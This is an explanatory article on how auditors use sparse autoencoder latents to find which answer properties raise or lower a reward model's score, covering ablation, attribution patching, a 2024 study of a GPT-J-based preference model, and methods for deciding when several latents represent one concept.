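# Choosing the Granularity of Features for Auditing Reward Models

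## How reward models are audited with learned features

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring the answer's quality. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Because people cannot rate millions of answers by hand, developers collect a smaller set of comparisons from human or AI judges and train the reward model to predict them. The language model can then learn any quirk that the reward model picked up from the comparisons.

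Auditors of reward models want to know which properties of an answer raise or lower its score. The score alone doesn't show this, so they take the activations (vectors of numbers) that the network computes while producing the score and break them into learned features that a person may be able to name. There is no predetermined level of detail for these features. A property such as "the answer contains a web address" may appear as one feature, as many narrow ones, or as near-copies at several depths of the network, and an auditor may recognize it in one form but miss it in another.

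### What a score means

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The last layer of a language model turns its final activation vector, the hidden state, into one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a reward head, a small linear layer with a single output. In the usual design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the head takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer as input. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this design as standard.

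The training data are prompts with two answers each, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons, connects these choices to scores. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, the score $r_i$ can take any value, and the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ on prompt $x$ is

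$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimizing the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

When two answers have the same score, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one. When the scores differ by 1, the judge has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer, and when they differ by 3, the chance is 95%.

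The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, and that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. So a score of 4.79 is neither good nor bad in itself, and training gives no basis for comparing it with the score of an answer to another prompt. Each additional point in the gap multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring answer is preferred by $e$, or about 2.7.

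A concept or learned feature is reward-relevant if its presence changes the score, but a feature that shifts the scores of both answers to a prompt by the same amount does not change the preference between them. An auditor should therefore measure how much a feature changes one answer's score relative to the other's.

### From activations to latents

Individual neurons are a poor place to look for named properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but the interference stays tolerable because few properties are present at any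 one time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions. It rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$f_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(a-b)+c_i\big), \qquad \hat a = b+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(a)\,d_i .$$

The encoder, on the left, computes an activation $f_i$ for each of $M$ learned units, or latents. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so most latents are off. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. Training sets the vectors $w_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ and the numbers $c_i$. $M$ is the dictionary size, or width, and is usually larger than the number of entries in $a$, often many times larger.

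With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum. A sparsity rule picks among them. The original rule adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, so that training minimizes

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(a),$$

with every $d_i$ held at length one (otherwise training could cut the penalty for free, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions). The penalty has a side effect. With $\lambda=1$, a lone latent whose true activation is 1 settles at 1/2, because a somewhat worse reconstruction buys a smaller penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed most of this shrinkage by splitting the encoder into a part that decides whether a latent is on, which carries the penalty, and a part that estimates how strongly, which does not. Another rule, TopK, does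 without a penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

Neither rule determines the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and found no kink in the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. They read this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

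The training objective also rewards good reconstruction from few active latents, not a match with human concepts, so a latent that a person can name is a hoped-for by-product. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for a property of the model that the unit may capture. An auditor's concept is a property of answers that the auditor can name and test, and it may not match any single latent. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. A second latent fired on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "they'll", and a third on those in "don't" and "won't". A person asked to list the concepts in the text would probably have treated all of these apostrophes as one concept.

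Similar descriptions are weak evidence that several latents are pieces of one concept. In an early attempt to find learned rewards with SAEs, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied a small language model after RLHF had pushed it toward positive movie reviews. They had GPT-4 describe 50 of its latents, and 21 of the descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of movies. But 13 of the descriptions for the untuned model did too. The researchers suspected that this was because their sample texts were all movie reviews, which would make a latent for negative opinions in general look like one for negative opinions of movies.

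### Ranking latents by their effect on the score

With tens of thousands of latents, an auditor needs to know which ones matter to the score. The direct test is ablation. The auditor runs the reward model on an answer, subtracts one latent's contribution from the activation at the layer where the SAE sits, and lets the rest of the network run on:

$$\Delta_i = r\big(a-f_i(a)\,d_i\big)-r(a).$$

Here $r(a)$ is the score as a function of the activation at that layer. If removing the latent raises the score, the latent had been lowering it. The auditor can also ablate a set of latents at once by subtracting the sum of their contributions, which is how *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines ablation. Because the auditor subtracts from the real activation rather than replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, whatever the SAE failed to capture still affects the score.

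Ablation needs a separate run of the network for each latent on each answer. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the slope of the score:

$$\hat\Delta_i = -f_i(a)\,\nabla r(a)\cdot d_i .$$

One backward pass, the same kind used to compute gradients in training, gives $\nabla r(a)$. The estimate for each latent then takes only a multiplication.

The estimate is exact when the SAE reads the hidden state just before a linear reward head with weight vector $w$. The score is then a constant plus $\sum_i f_i(a)\,(w\cdot d_i)$ plus a remainder from the reconstruction error, so removing latent $i$ lowers it by exactly $f_i(a)\,(w\cdot d_i)$. *IR³* (2026) uses this sum as a "scorecard" for auditing. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools to reward models, likewise uses the head's weight vector as the axis for all its measurements.

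Earlier in the network, the score depends on the activation through many nonlinear steps, so a slope can give a poor estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error into a term that depends on the output's curvature and a smaller remainder. The curvature from the network downstream of the component under study was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two hardly correlated, so an auditor cannot spot a bad estimate by looking at the component alone. The paper proposes screening everything with a method that takes little compute, then correcting only the estimates whose curvature term is large relative to the estimate itself. Its experiments did not measure the extra curvature that an SAE's encoder introduces. For SAE latents in a 70-million-parameter language model, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found attribution patching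 accurate except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the latent's actual activation and zero. It requires a few more passes but approximates the curve more accurately.

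Some audits do not test whether features affect the reward model's score. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and ranked the latents by how much their activation differed between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o described the top latent as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, although the latent fired more strongly on the chosen, supposedly safer answers. Comparing activations this way takes little compute and can point to interesting latents, but it shows only that a latent correlates with the judges' choices, and the score might not depend on it.

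### The 2024 preference-model study

In 2024 Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann applied these tools to an open-source reward model (they call it a "preference model") of about 7 billion parameters. It was built on GPT-J, an older language model, and trained on Anthropic's public data set of about 160,000 pairs of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The study is small and informal, and the reward model was weak even for its time. On most of its training pairs, it scored the chosen answer only 1.36 points higher than the rejected one on average. The study is still a good starting point because it shows, latent by latent, how a few simple concepts appear to an auditor.

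Riggs and Brinkmann trained gated SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, at six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20). The SAEs read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They took the 2,000 pairs of answers from the training data with the largest gaps between the two answers' scores. Ablating 32,000 latents one by one on these 4,000 answers could take up to 128 million runs for a single layer, so they first screened the latents using attribution patching with four steps of integrated gradients. They then ablated each of the top 300 individually to measure its true effect.

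In one of the clearer results, a latent in layer 12 fired on "know" after "I don't". Ablating it raised the score of one chosen answer from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected answer's score did not change because the latent did not fire there. The increase of 1.23 is nearly the average margin by which chosen answers outscore rejected ones, though Riggs picked this example from those where the ablation had the largest effect.

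The reward model's penalty for repeated text was harder to trace, because ablating the obvious latent removed only part of it. A further search found a second latent, which fired on punctuation after repeated text. With both latents ablated, several of the test answers scored about the same. The two latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14. This is well above the typical value of around 0.016 for random directions in about 4,000 dimensions, but few people would take it as a sign that the two latents belong together.

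Web addresses scored worst of all, and an invented address earned a lower score than an irrelevant fact about Paris. No single latent represented "contains a web address". Different latents fired on "https", the "://" after it, the ".com" or ".org", and the "/" after ".com", and many of their decoder directions were close to one another. Riggs ablated the top five together, but the gap did not close.

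The reward model had a similar bias toward politeness. Wrapping "France's capital is Paris" in "Thank you. No problem!" raised its score, and four latents accounted for much of the increase. One fired on "Thank you!", one on "No problem!" when thanks had come before, one on the word "problem" in the same phrase, and one on punctuation after "thank you". Ablating all four sharply reduced the increase. This returned the score to that of the plain answer for two of the test wordings, but not fully for another. Conceding the point to the user ("You're right", "I stand corrected") also raised the score substantially, through three latents.

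Readers of the study traced some of these habits to the training data. One searched the training pairs and found "https://" only in the rejected answer 940 times and only in the chosen answer 199 times. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model that knew only whether an answer contained an address would do best to lower the score of answers with one by $\ln(940/199)$, or about 1.6 points. For "I don't know" the counts were 230 and 165, which would justify a penalty of only about 0.3 points. These counts could explain where the rules of thumb came from, but each rule favors the wrong answer in many training pairs. Nobody checked whether the model handles those pairs through other latents or gets them wrong.

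Another reader asked whether the SAEs were needed, since developers already find such quirks by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. The objection is strong for web addresses, because a text search for eight characters is enough to pick out the concept. Riggs replied that latents isolate an effect better than edits do, because someone who shortens an answer to test for length also removes punctuation, which has its own effect on the score. The study did not compare the two methods. It also looked at little more than one percent of the pairs, so it could not have found every reward-relevant latent, and its test prompts were short.

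The failure with web addresses has several possible causes, and the published ablations cannot distinguish between them. Other latents for the same concept may have remained, either lower in the ranking or at other layers; Riggs warned that training SAEs on the residual stream at several layers produces near-duplicates. Some of the penalty may have come from the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. An answer that consists of an address also differs from a sentence about Paris in other ways, so some of the gap may have been unrelated to web addresses.

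One of the study's negative results suggests the first of these. Some highly ranked latents fired on movie titles and the names of famous people, but prompts built around titles and names did not change the score as expected. Riggs later thought these latents were part of a larger set for items in a list, much like the set of web-address latents. If so, the latents were ranked correctly but mislabeled, because each showed only part of what the reward model responded to.

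Splitting a concept across latents also distorts the ranking. Suppose a web address lowers an answer's reward by three points, and five latents contribute equally and additively to that penalty. Ablated one at a time, each shows an effect of 0.6 and ranks below any concept that lowers the reward by one point through a single latent. An auditor working down the list would reach the smaller problem first, and might then note "slash after .com" as a curiosity. A smaller dictionary might have put the whole address into one latent, or merged it into a broader latent for links, code and punctuation. A larger one might have split it further, or left a general latent inactive wherever a narrower one fired instead. This leaves open which granularity would have shown the auditor one concept.

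## Deciding when two latents are the same concept

Riggs could group the web-address latents by eye because the test prompts contained web addresses. An auditor sorting tens of thousands of latents needs a test that works on any pair. Researchers have used four tests: whether the latents have similar decoder directions, whether they fire on the same inputs, whether removing them changes the output in the same way, and whether their verbal descriptions agree. These tests often give conflicting results. Comparing the effects of removal is also less informative in a reward model than one might expect, because the output is a single number.

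### Comparing directions and activations

Suvorikova and colleagues write direction, activation and effect as three cosines. With decoder directions $d_j$ of length one, activations $f_j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over inputs, decoder similarity and co-activation are

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k)=d_j\cdot d_k,\qquad \rho(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_jf_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}} .$$

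Decoder similarity runs from −1 to 1. Co-activation runs from 0, for latents that never fire together, to 1, for latents whose activations always keep the same proportion. If one latent fires on 100 inputs and another on 25 of those inputs, always at the same strength, their co-activation is $25/\sqrt{100\cdot 25}=0.5$.

Unlike a correlation, this formula does not subtract the average activation, so latents that are nearly always on can have a high co-activation by chance. Two unrelated on-off latents have a co-activation of 0.9 if each fires on 90% of inputs, but 0.01 if each fires on 1%. High co-activation is therefore better evidence that two latents are the same concept when they are rare than when they are common.

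Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that decoder similarity and co-activation do not constrain each other, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. In one example, the network's activation always points along a single direction $g$, with varying strength $z$. One latent fires when $z$ is at most 2, another fires when $z$ is above 2, and both have $g$ as their decoder direction. The two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 but a co-activation of 0, because they never fire together.

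In the other example, the activation is always $z(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One latent supplies the part along $g_1$ and another the part along $g_2$, both with activation $z$. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

Training makes the perpendicular pair less likely than the pair that divides one direction by strength. Under the usual sparsity penalty, the perpendicular pair incurs a penalty of $2z$, while a single latent pointing along the diagonal would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt2\,z$ (about 1.41$z$). The penalty therefore favors merging latents that always fire together, but not latents that divide one direction by strength, since only one of those is on at a time and the penalty is $z$ whether or not they are merged.

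The two measures also give different results in trained SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs, each with 64 latents and differing only in their random starting weights, on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for children's stories. About 1% of latents had a partner in another SAE with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. With the same cutoff for co-activation, 29% to 31% had a partner, depending on the topic of the stories. The cutoff may not be equally strict for both measures, but an auditor who used only decoder directions would have missed most of the latents that had a partner firing on much the same text.

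A matching decoder direction doesn't guarantee that a latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that have the right decoder direction but almost never fire, because TopK keeps only the largest activations and other latents nearly always have larger ones. The encoder determines when a latent fires, so some researchers compare encoder vectors too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a latent as shared between two SAEs only if the encoder and decoder comparisons both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

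### Comparing effects on the output

Two latents might have different directions but do the same job. To test for this, let $F$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a$ into an output, and let $e_j$ be the change in output when the auditor ablates latent $j$. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}},\qquad e_j=F(a-f_jd_j)-F(a).$$

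A language model's outputs are its logits, the scores it gives each possible next token. Two latents have high causal similarity if removing either one changes the same tokens' logits in the same direction on the same inputs.

For small changes, the slope of $F$ can stand in for the ablation, as in attribution patching. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every entry of $a$. Then $e_j\approx -f_j\,Jd_j$. If $J$ is the same for every input, the vectors $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$ come out of the averages, and the formula splits into two factors:

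$$s_{\text{caus}}^{\text{lin}}(j,k)=\rho(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

Linearized causal similarity is thus co-activation times the cosine between the two decoder directions after the network transforms them. Since no cosine exceeds 1, two latents can never be more similar in effect than in activation. If $J$ varies between inputs, a similar limit holds, but with co-activation weighted toward inputs where the output responds strongly.

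The transformation can change angles drastically. Perpendicular decoder directions can have identical effects if the network maps both to the same output change, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. For example, let $d_j$ be proportional to $u+0.1v$ and $d_k$ to $u-0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so that their decoder similarity is 0.98. If only $v$ affects the output, one latent pushes the output up exactly as much as the other pushes it down. An auditor who merged these latents based on their directions would see a group with little or no effect, although each latent affects the reward by itself.

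### What changes when the output is one score

Suvorikova and colleagues state the factorization for outputs of any size. For a reward model the output is the score $r$, so $J$ has a single row and $Jd_j$ is a single number. Call it $v_j$: the number of points by which the score changes per unit of latent $j$'s activation. The cosine between two single numbers can only be 1 or −1:

$$\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)=\frac{v_jv_k}{|v_j|\,|v_k|}=\pm1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{\text{caus}}^{\text{lin}}(j,k)=\pm\,\rho(j,k).$$

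The sign is positive if both latents move the score in the same direction and negative if they move it in opposite directions. If either latent has no effect, the cosine is undefined. Apart from this sign, causal similarity is just co-activation. It does not reflect the size of the effects. For example, a latent that raises the score by three points and one that raises it by a hundredth of a point have a similarity of 1 if they always fire in proportion.

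Unrelated concepts that always occur together will look identical when compared by causal similarity. Suppose that every answer in the audit data with a numbered list also ends with an offer of further help, and that both raise the reward model's score. The latents for the list and the offer will have a causal similarity close to 1. In a language model, they would probably promote different words, so the cosine between their effects would separate them. A reward model's score has only one dimension, so it can't separate them in this way. The auditor needs answers that contain only one of the two concepts, such as a list without an offer, and may have to write them.

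A split concept has the opposite problem. Suppose one latent fires on links to news sites and another on links to shops. Each lowers the score by three points, and no answer contains both kinds of link. Their causal similarity is 0, although an auditor might well label both "contains a web address". This is true even without the linear approximation, because ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so at least one of the two effects is zero for every answer.

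The auditor could instead compare the latents' average effects on the score, measuring each latent on the answers where it fires. The two link latents would match, since each lowers the score by three points. But repeated text might also lower the score by three points, and it is a different concept from a web address. Equal effects are a reason to examine two latents together, but the auditor still has to use their directions, activating texts or descriptions to decide whether they represent the same concept.

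In real reward models, this result is exact just before a linear reward head, as attribution patching is. It is also exact for a design that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They cut off a language model at its middle layer, pass the last token's activation through an SAE encoder, and train a linear head on the latents, so the score is a weighted sum of latent activations.

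A constant Jacobian is an idealization for an SAE in the middle of an ordinary reward model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same latents in many contexts at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and compared how the logits changed. Few latents changed the logits in one consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects in a handful of directions, while the effects of latents involved in copying or following rules in the prompt were mostly scattered. Hoang and colleagues did not test reward models. A reward model outputs a single number, so the same inconsistency would appear as effects that change in size, or sometimes in sign, from answer to answer.

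Using the reward head's weights as the slope for earlier parts of the network does not solve the problem. *reward-lens* tested this on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, with about 695 answer pairs for each. It ranked the attention and feedforward blocks by their linear contribution to the score, then by how much swapping each block's activations between the chosen and rejected answers changed the score. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, so the linear contributions were no guide to the measured effects.

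When the slope varies across answers, causal similarity carries information that co-activation lacks. Removing a latent changes the score of each answer, and causal similarity is the cosine between two latents' lists of these changes. Suppose two latents fire equally strongly on two answers. If removing one changes the scores by +1 and +1, and removing the other changes them by +1 and −1, their causal similarity is 0 even though their co-activation is 1. Causal similarity can therefore distinguish two concepts that always occur together, provided the network uses them differently. It is still 0 for latents that never fire on the same answer.

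Co-activation depends on what counts as one input. Suvorikova and colleagues compute it token by token, so a latent for "https" and a latent for the "://" after it have a co-activation near 0, because they fire on neighboring tokens. The whole answer is a more natural unit for an audit, since the reward model gives one score per answer. If the auditor adds up each latent's activations over the answer, the two latents fire on the same answers and their co-activation is close to 1. They are co-firing parts of one concept, as are the four latents for "Thank you. No problem!" in the 2024 study. However, counting by answer also makes unrelated latents overlap more, because many latents fire somewhere in a long answer.

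### A split concept in numbers

Splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces one broad latent of a smaller SAE with several latents that fire on different cases. Suvorikova and colleagues model it with a parent latent of activation $z$ and child latents that divide the parent's inputs between them. On its own share of the inputs each child has the same activation as the parent, and elsewhere it is off. All of them have the same decoder direction. Let $m=\mathbb{E}[z^2]$ be the parent's energy (its average squared activation) and $m_i$ the part of it that falls on child $i$'s inputs. Then $\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{parent}}f_i]=m_i$, and

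$$\rho(\text{parent},i)=\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}} .$$

If the parent splits evenly into $n$ children, its co-activation with each is $1/\sqrt n$. That is 0.71 for two children, 0.58 for three, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten. With a cutoff of 0.7, an auditor would match the parent to both children if it splits into two, but to none of them if it splits into three, although in each case the children together cover everything the parent did. If the split is uneven and one of two children has 90% of the energy, the co-activations are 0.95 and 0.32, so the auditor would match the large child and treat the small one as new.

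The children never fire together, so their co-activation is 0 however many there are. An auditor who has only the larger SAE therefore won't find the split by looking for latents that fire together. Decoder similarity would find it in this model, where the children share one direction, but in a trained SAE each child's direction may also reflect what is particular to its own cases. With a smaller SAE in which the parent has not split, the auditor can match the children to the parent, but a pairwise cutoff is a poor way to do this.

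### Dividing a latent among several partners

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the pairwise decision with a transport plan. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, looks for the most efficient way to move material from one set of places to another, given how much each place holds or must receive. Here the places are latents, and the material is activation energy.

The method gives latent $j$ of SAE $A$ a weight $a_j$, its share of the total energy of all latents in $A$. Latent $k$ of SAE $B$ gets a weight $b_k$ in the same way. Moving energy from $j$ to $k$ costs $c_{jk}=2(1-\rho(j,k))$ per unit, which is 0 for latents that always fire in proportion and 2 for latents that never fire together. The plan $P$ is the table of nonnegative amounts that minimizes

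$$\sum_{j,k}c_{jk}P_{jk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b),\qquad \sum_kP_{jk}=a_j,\quad \sum_jP_{jk}=b_k .$$

The two constraints require each latent in one dictionary to send out all of its weight and each latent in the other to receive exactly its own weight. The KL term measures how far the plan is from spreading each latent's weight across the whole of the other dictionary in proportion to the weights there. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore makes the matches less sharp.

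The fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the part of latent $j$'s energy that the plan assigns to latent $k$. If a parent splits evenly into three children and we ignore all other latents, the constraints allow only one plan, which assigns a third of the parent's energy to each child. The three fractions add up to 1, so the auditor can see that the children fully account for the parent, even though each child's co-activation with the parent is only 0.58. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same energy, and the fractions will be less tidy.

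Such a match can be lopsided, as it is for one pair of latents from the TinyStories SAEs. Latent 21 of one SAE and latent 13 of another both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, with $\varepsilon=0.10$, the plan assigned 98.75% of latent 21's energy to latent 13, but that energy made up only 54.76% of latent 13's total. The percentages differ because latent 13 has about 1.8 times as much weight in its dictionary as latent 21 has in its own. Latent 13 also seems to be broader: 54% of its energy fell on words from a preset list of family members, compared with 81% for latent 21. The fractions suggest that latent 21 is nearly contained in latent 13, even though both SAEs have the same dictionary size. A yes-or-no test of whether the latents are the same would not show this.

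Suvorikova and colleagues warn that a high fraction does not establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output. The fractions also depend on $\varepsilon$, as comparing an SAE with itself shows. Each latent should then match itself. For TinyStories-1M, the plan matched 99.8% of the energy correctly at $\varepsilon=0.10$, but only 21% at $\varepsilon=0.60$. For Pythia-160M, a larger language model, it matched less than 30% correctly even at $\varepsilon=0.10$. Fractions for Pythia-160M would mostly reflect the blurring, so an auditor should run the self-comparison before relying on any fractions.

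The choice of cost matters even more for a reward model. In absorption, a general latent does not fire on cases that a more specific latent covers instead. Suppose SAE $A$ has a general latent and a specific one. In SAE $B$, the general latent does not fire on the specific cases, where a single combined latent represents both. Suppose 20% of the energy of $A$'s general latent falls on these cases. With costs based on co-activation and a very small $\varepsilon$, the plan sends that 20% to the combined latent, along with all the energy of $A$'s specific latent, which fires on exactly the same inputs as the combined latent.

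Suvorikova and colleagues then work through an example that uses causal similarity and a single output number, which the general concept raises and the specific concept lowers. On the specific cases the general concept has the larger effect, so the combined latent raises the output, and its causal similarity to the specific latent is −1. The lowest-cost plan now sends all the specific latent's energy to $B$'s general latent, even though the two never fire together. An auditor who wants to trace concepts from one SAE to another is safer using co-activation as the cost and measuring the effect on the score separately.

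*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses the same mathematics for a different comparison. It represents each latent as a distribution over the activations on which it fires, and measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one latent's distribution into another's. This gives a distance for each pair of latents, including pairs from different layers. Each distance is computed independently of the other pairs, so the distances do not show how a parent's energy divides among its children.

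### Comparing verbal descriptions

None of these measures depends on what a person would call the latents. Researchers can also compare descriptions of the latents, which they usually have a language model write. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) does this at scale by giving the language model snippets of text on which a latent fires, together with the activations, and asking it to propose a description.

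Latents with similar decoder directions tend to have similar descriptions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, paired the latents of two SAEs from separate training runs on Pythia-160M and had a language model rate how similar the descriptions in each pair were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a decoder similarity below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. The average was 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58. That last range is wide and contains most of the pairs, so we can't tell from the ratings where in it the descriptions begin to match. Paulo and Belrose give an example of a pair with an alignment of 0.44, in which one latent's description was about abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations and the other's was "Punctuation marks".

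These descriptions come from the text that makes a latent fire, so comparing them is partly an indirect way of comparing activations and reveals little about the latents' effects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, described 215 latents of Gemma-2-2B twice, once by what activates them and once by which words they promote. The two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of the latents. Most of these differing descriptions were still related. For example, one latent fires on text about tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". About 7% of the latents had descriptions with no clear connection, such as one that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

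Other work on language models supports this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining input and output evidence gave better descriptions than using either alone. A reward model outputs a score instead of words, so a latent's effect on the output is only a rise or fall in that score. An auditor can learn from a description when a latent fires, but needs an ablation to measure how the latent changes the score.

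Liu and colleagues' method for checking descriptions would also help test whether two latents are the same concept. A language model writes texts that fit a latent's description and near misses that don't. The description passes if at least 80% of the fitting texts activate the latent and at least 80% of the near misses don't. An auditor could then test a second latent on the same texts. If it also passes, the evidence that the two latents match goes beyond the similar wording of their descriptions. Latents that split a concept between them would usually fail, because each activates on only some of the fitting texts, but the results would show which cases each one covers.

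Decoder directions of latents at different layers are comparable only if the layers share a space, as they roughly do in the residual stream. Co-activation and effects on the score can be compared even without a shared space. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked latents across layers by decoder similarity and by the overlap between the inputs on which they fire. Some linked latents had apparently unrelated descriptions, which helped the researchers find incorrect descriptions. The table compares how well each test detects the pieces of a split, co-firing parts, and cross-layer copies (latents at different layers that carry the same information).

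| Test | Pieces of a split | Co-firing parts | Cross-layer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | Often, if the pieces keep a common direction | Sometimes: many web-address latents were close, but the repeated-text pair had a cosine of only 0.14 | Sometimes, if the layers share a space |
| Co-activation | Parent with child, but weakly for small children; never child with child | Yes, if counted by answer, but it also matches unrelated concepts that always occur together | Yes, with the same false matches |
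| Effect on the score | As for co-activation; equal average effects are only a hint | Yes, with mostly the same false matches as co-activation | Often, though a remaining copy can hide the effect |
| Verbal descriptions | Sometimes, though each may name only a narrow case | Rarely, since each names a fragment such as "slash after .com" | Usually, if the descriptions are correct |
| Transport plan | Yes, between a smaller and a larger SAE; not within one SAE | Yes, between two SAEs | Untested: Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs from the same layer |

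## What a larger dictionary does to one concept

Besides causing splitting and absorption, a larger dictionary may combine one latent with another. It also has latents for information that a smaller dictionary leaves out. Small dictionaries, in turn, blend concepts that tend to occur together. These differences affect what an auditor sees when ablating one latent at a time.

### Splitting and absorption

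The best-known case of splitting involves base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small SAE and three in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the three as firing on letters, on digits, and on base64 that encodes ASCII text.

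Some splits are easy to recognize. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) looked for latents that indicate a word's first letter in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03. A second latent clearly helped for "L" but hardly at all for "N". They consider these splits mostly harmless because a person can still identify each piece. In an audit, however, the pieces must first rank high enough for someone to look at them.

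Absorption is harder to notice. The same study found a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on nearly every test word beginning with "s", but on "short" a separate latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Ablating it made the model much less likely to name "S" as the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect almost vanished, so this component must have been responsible for it.

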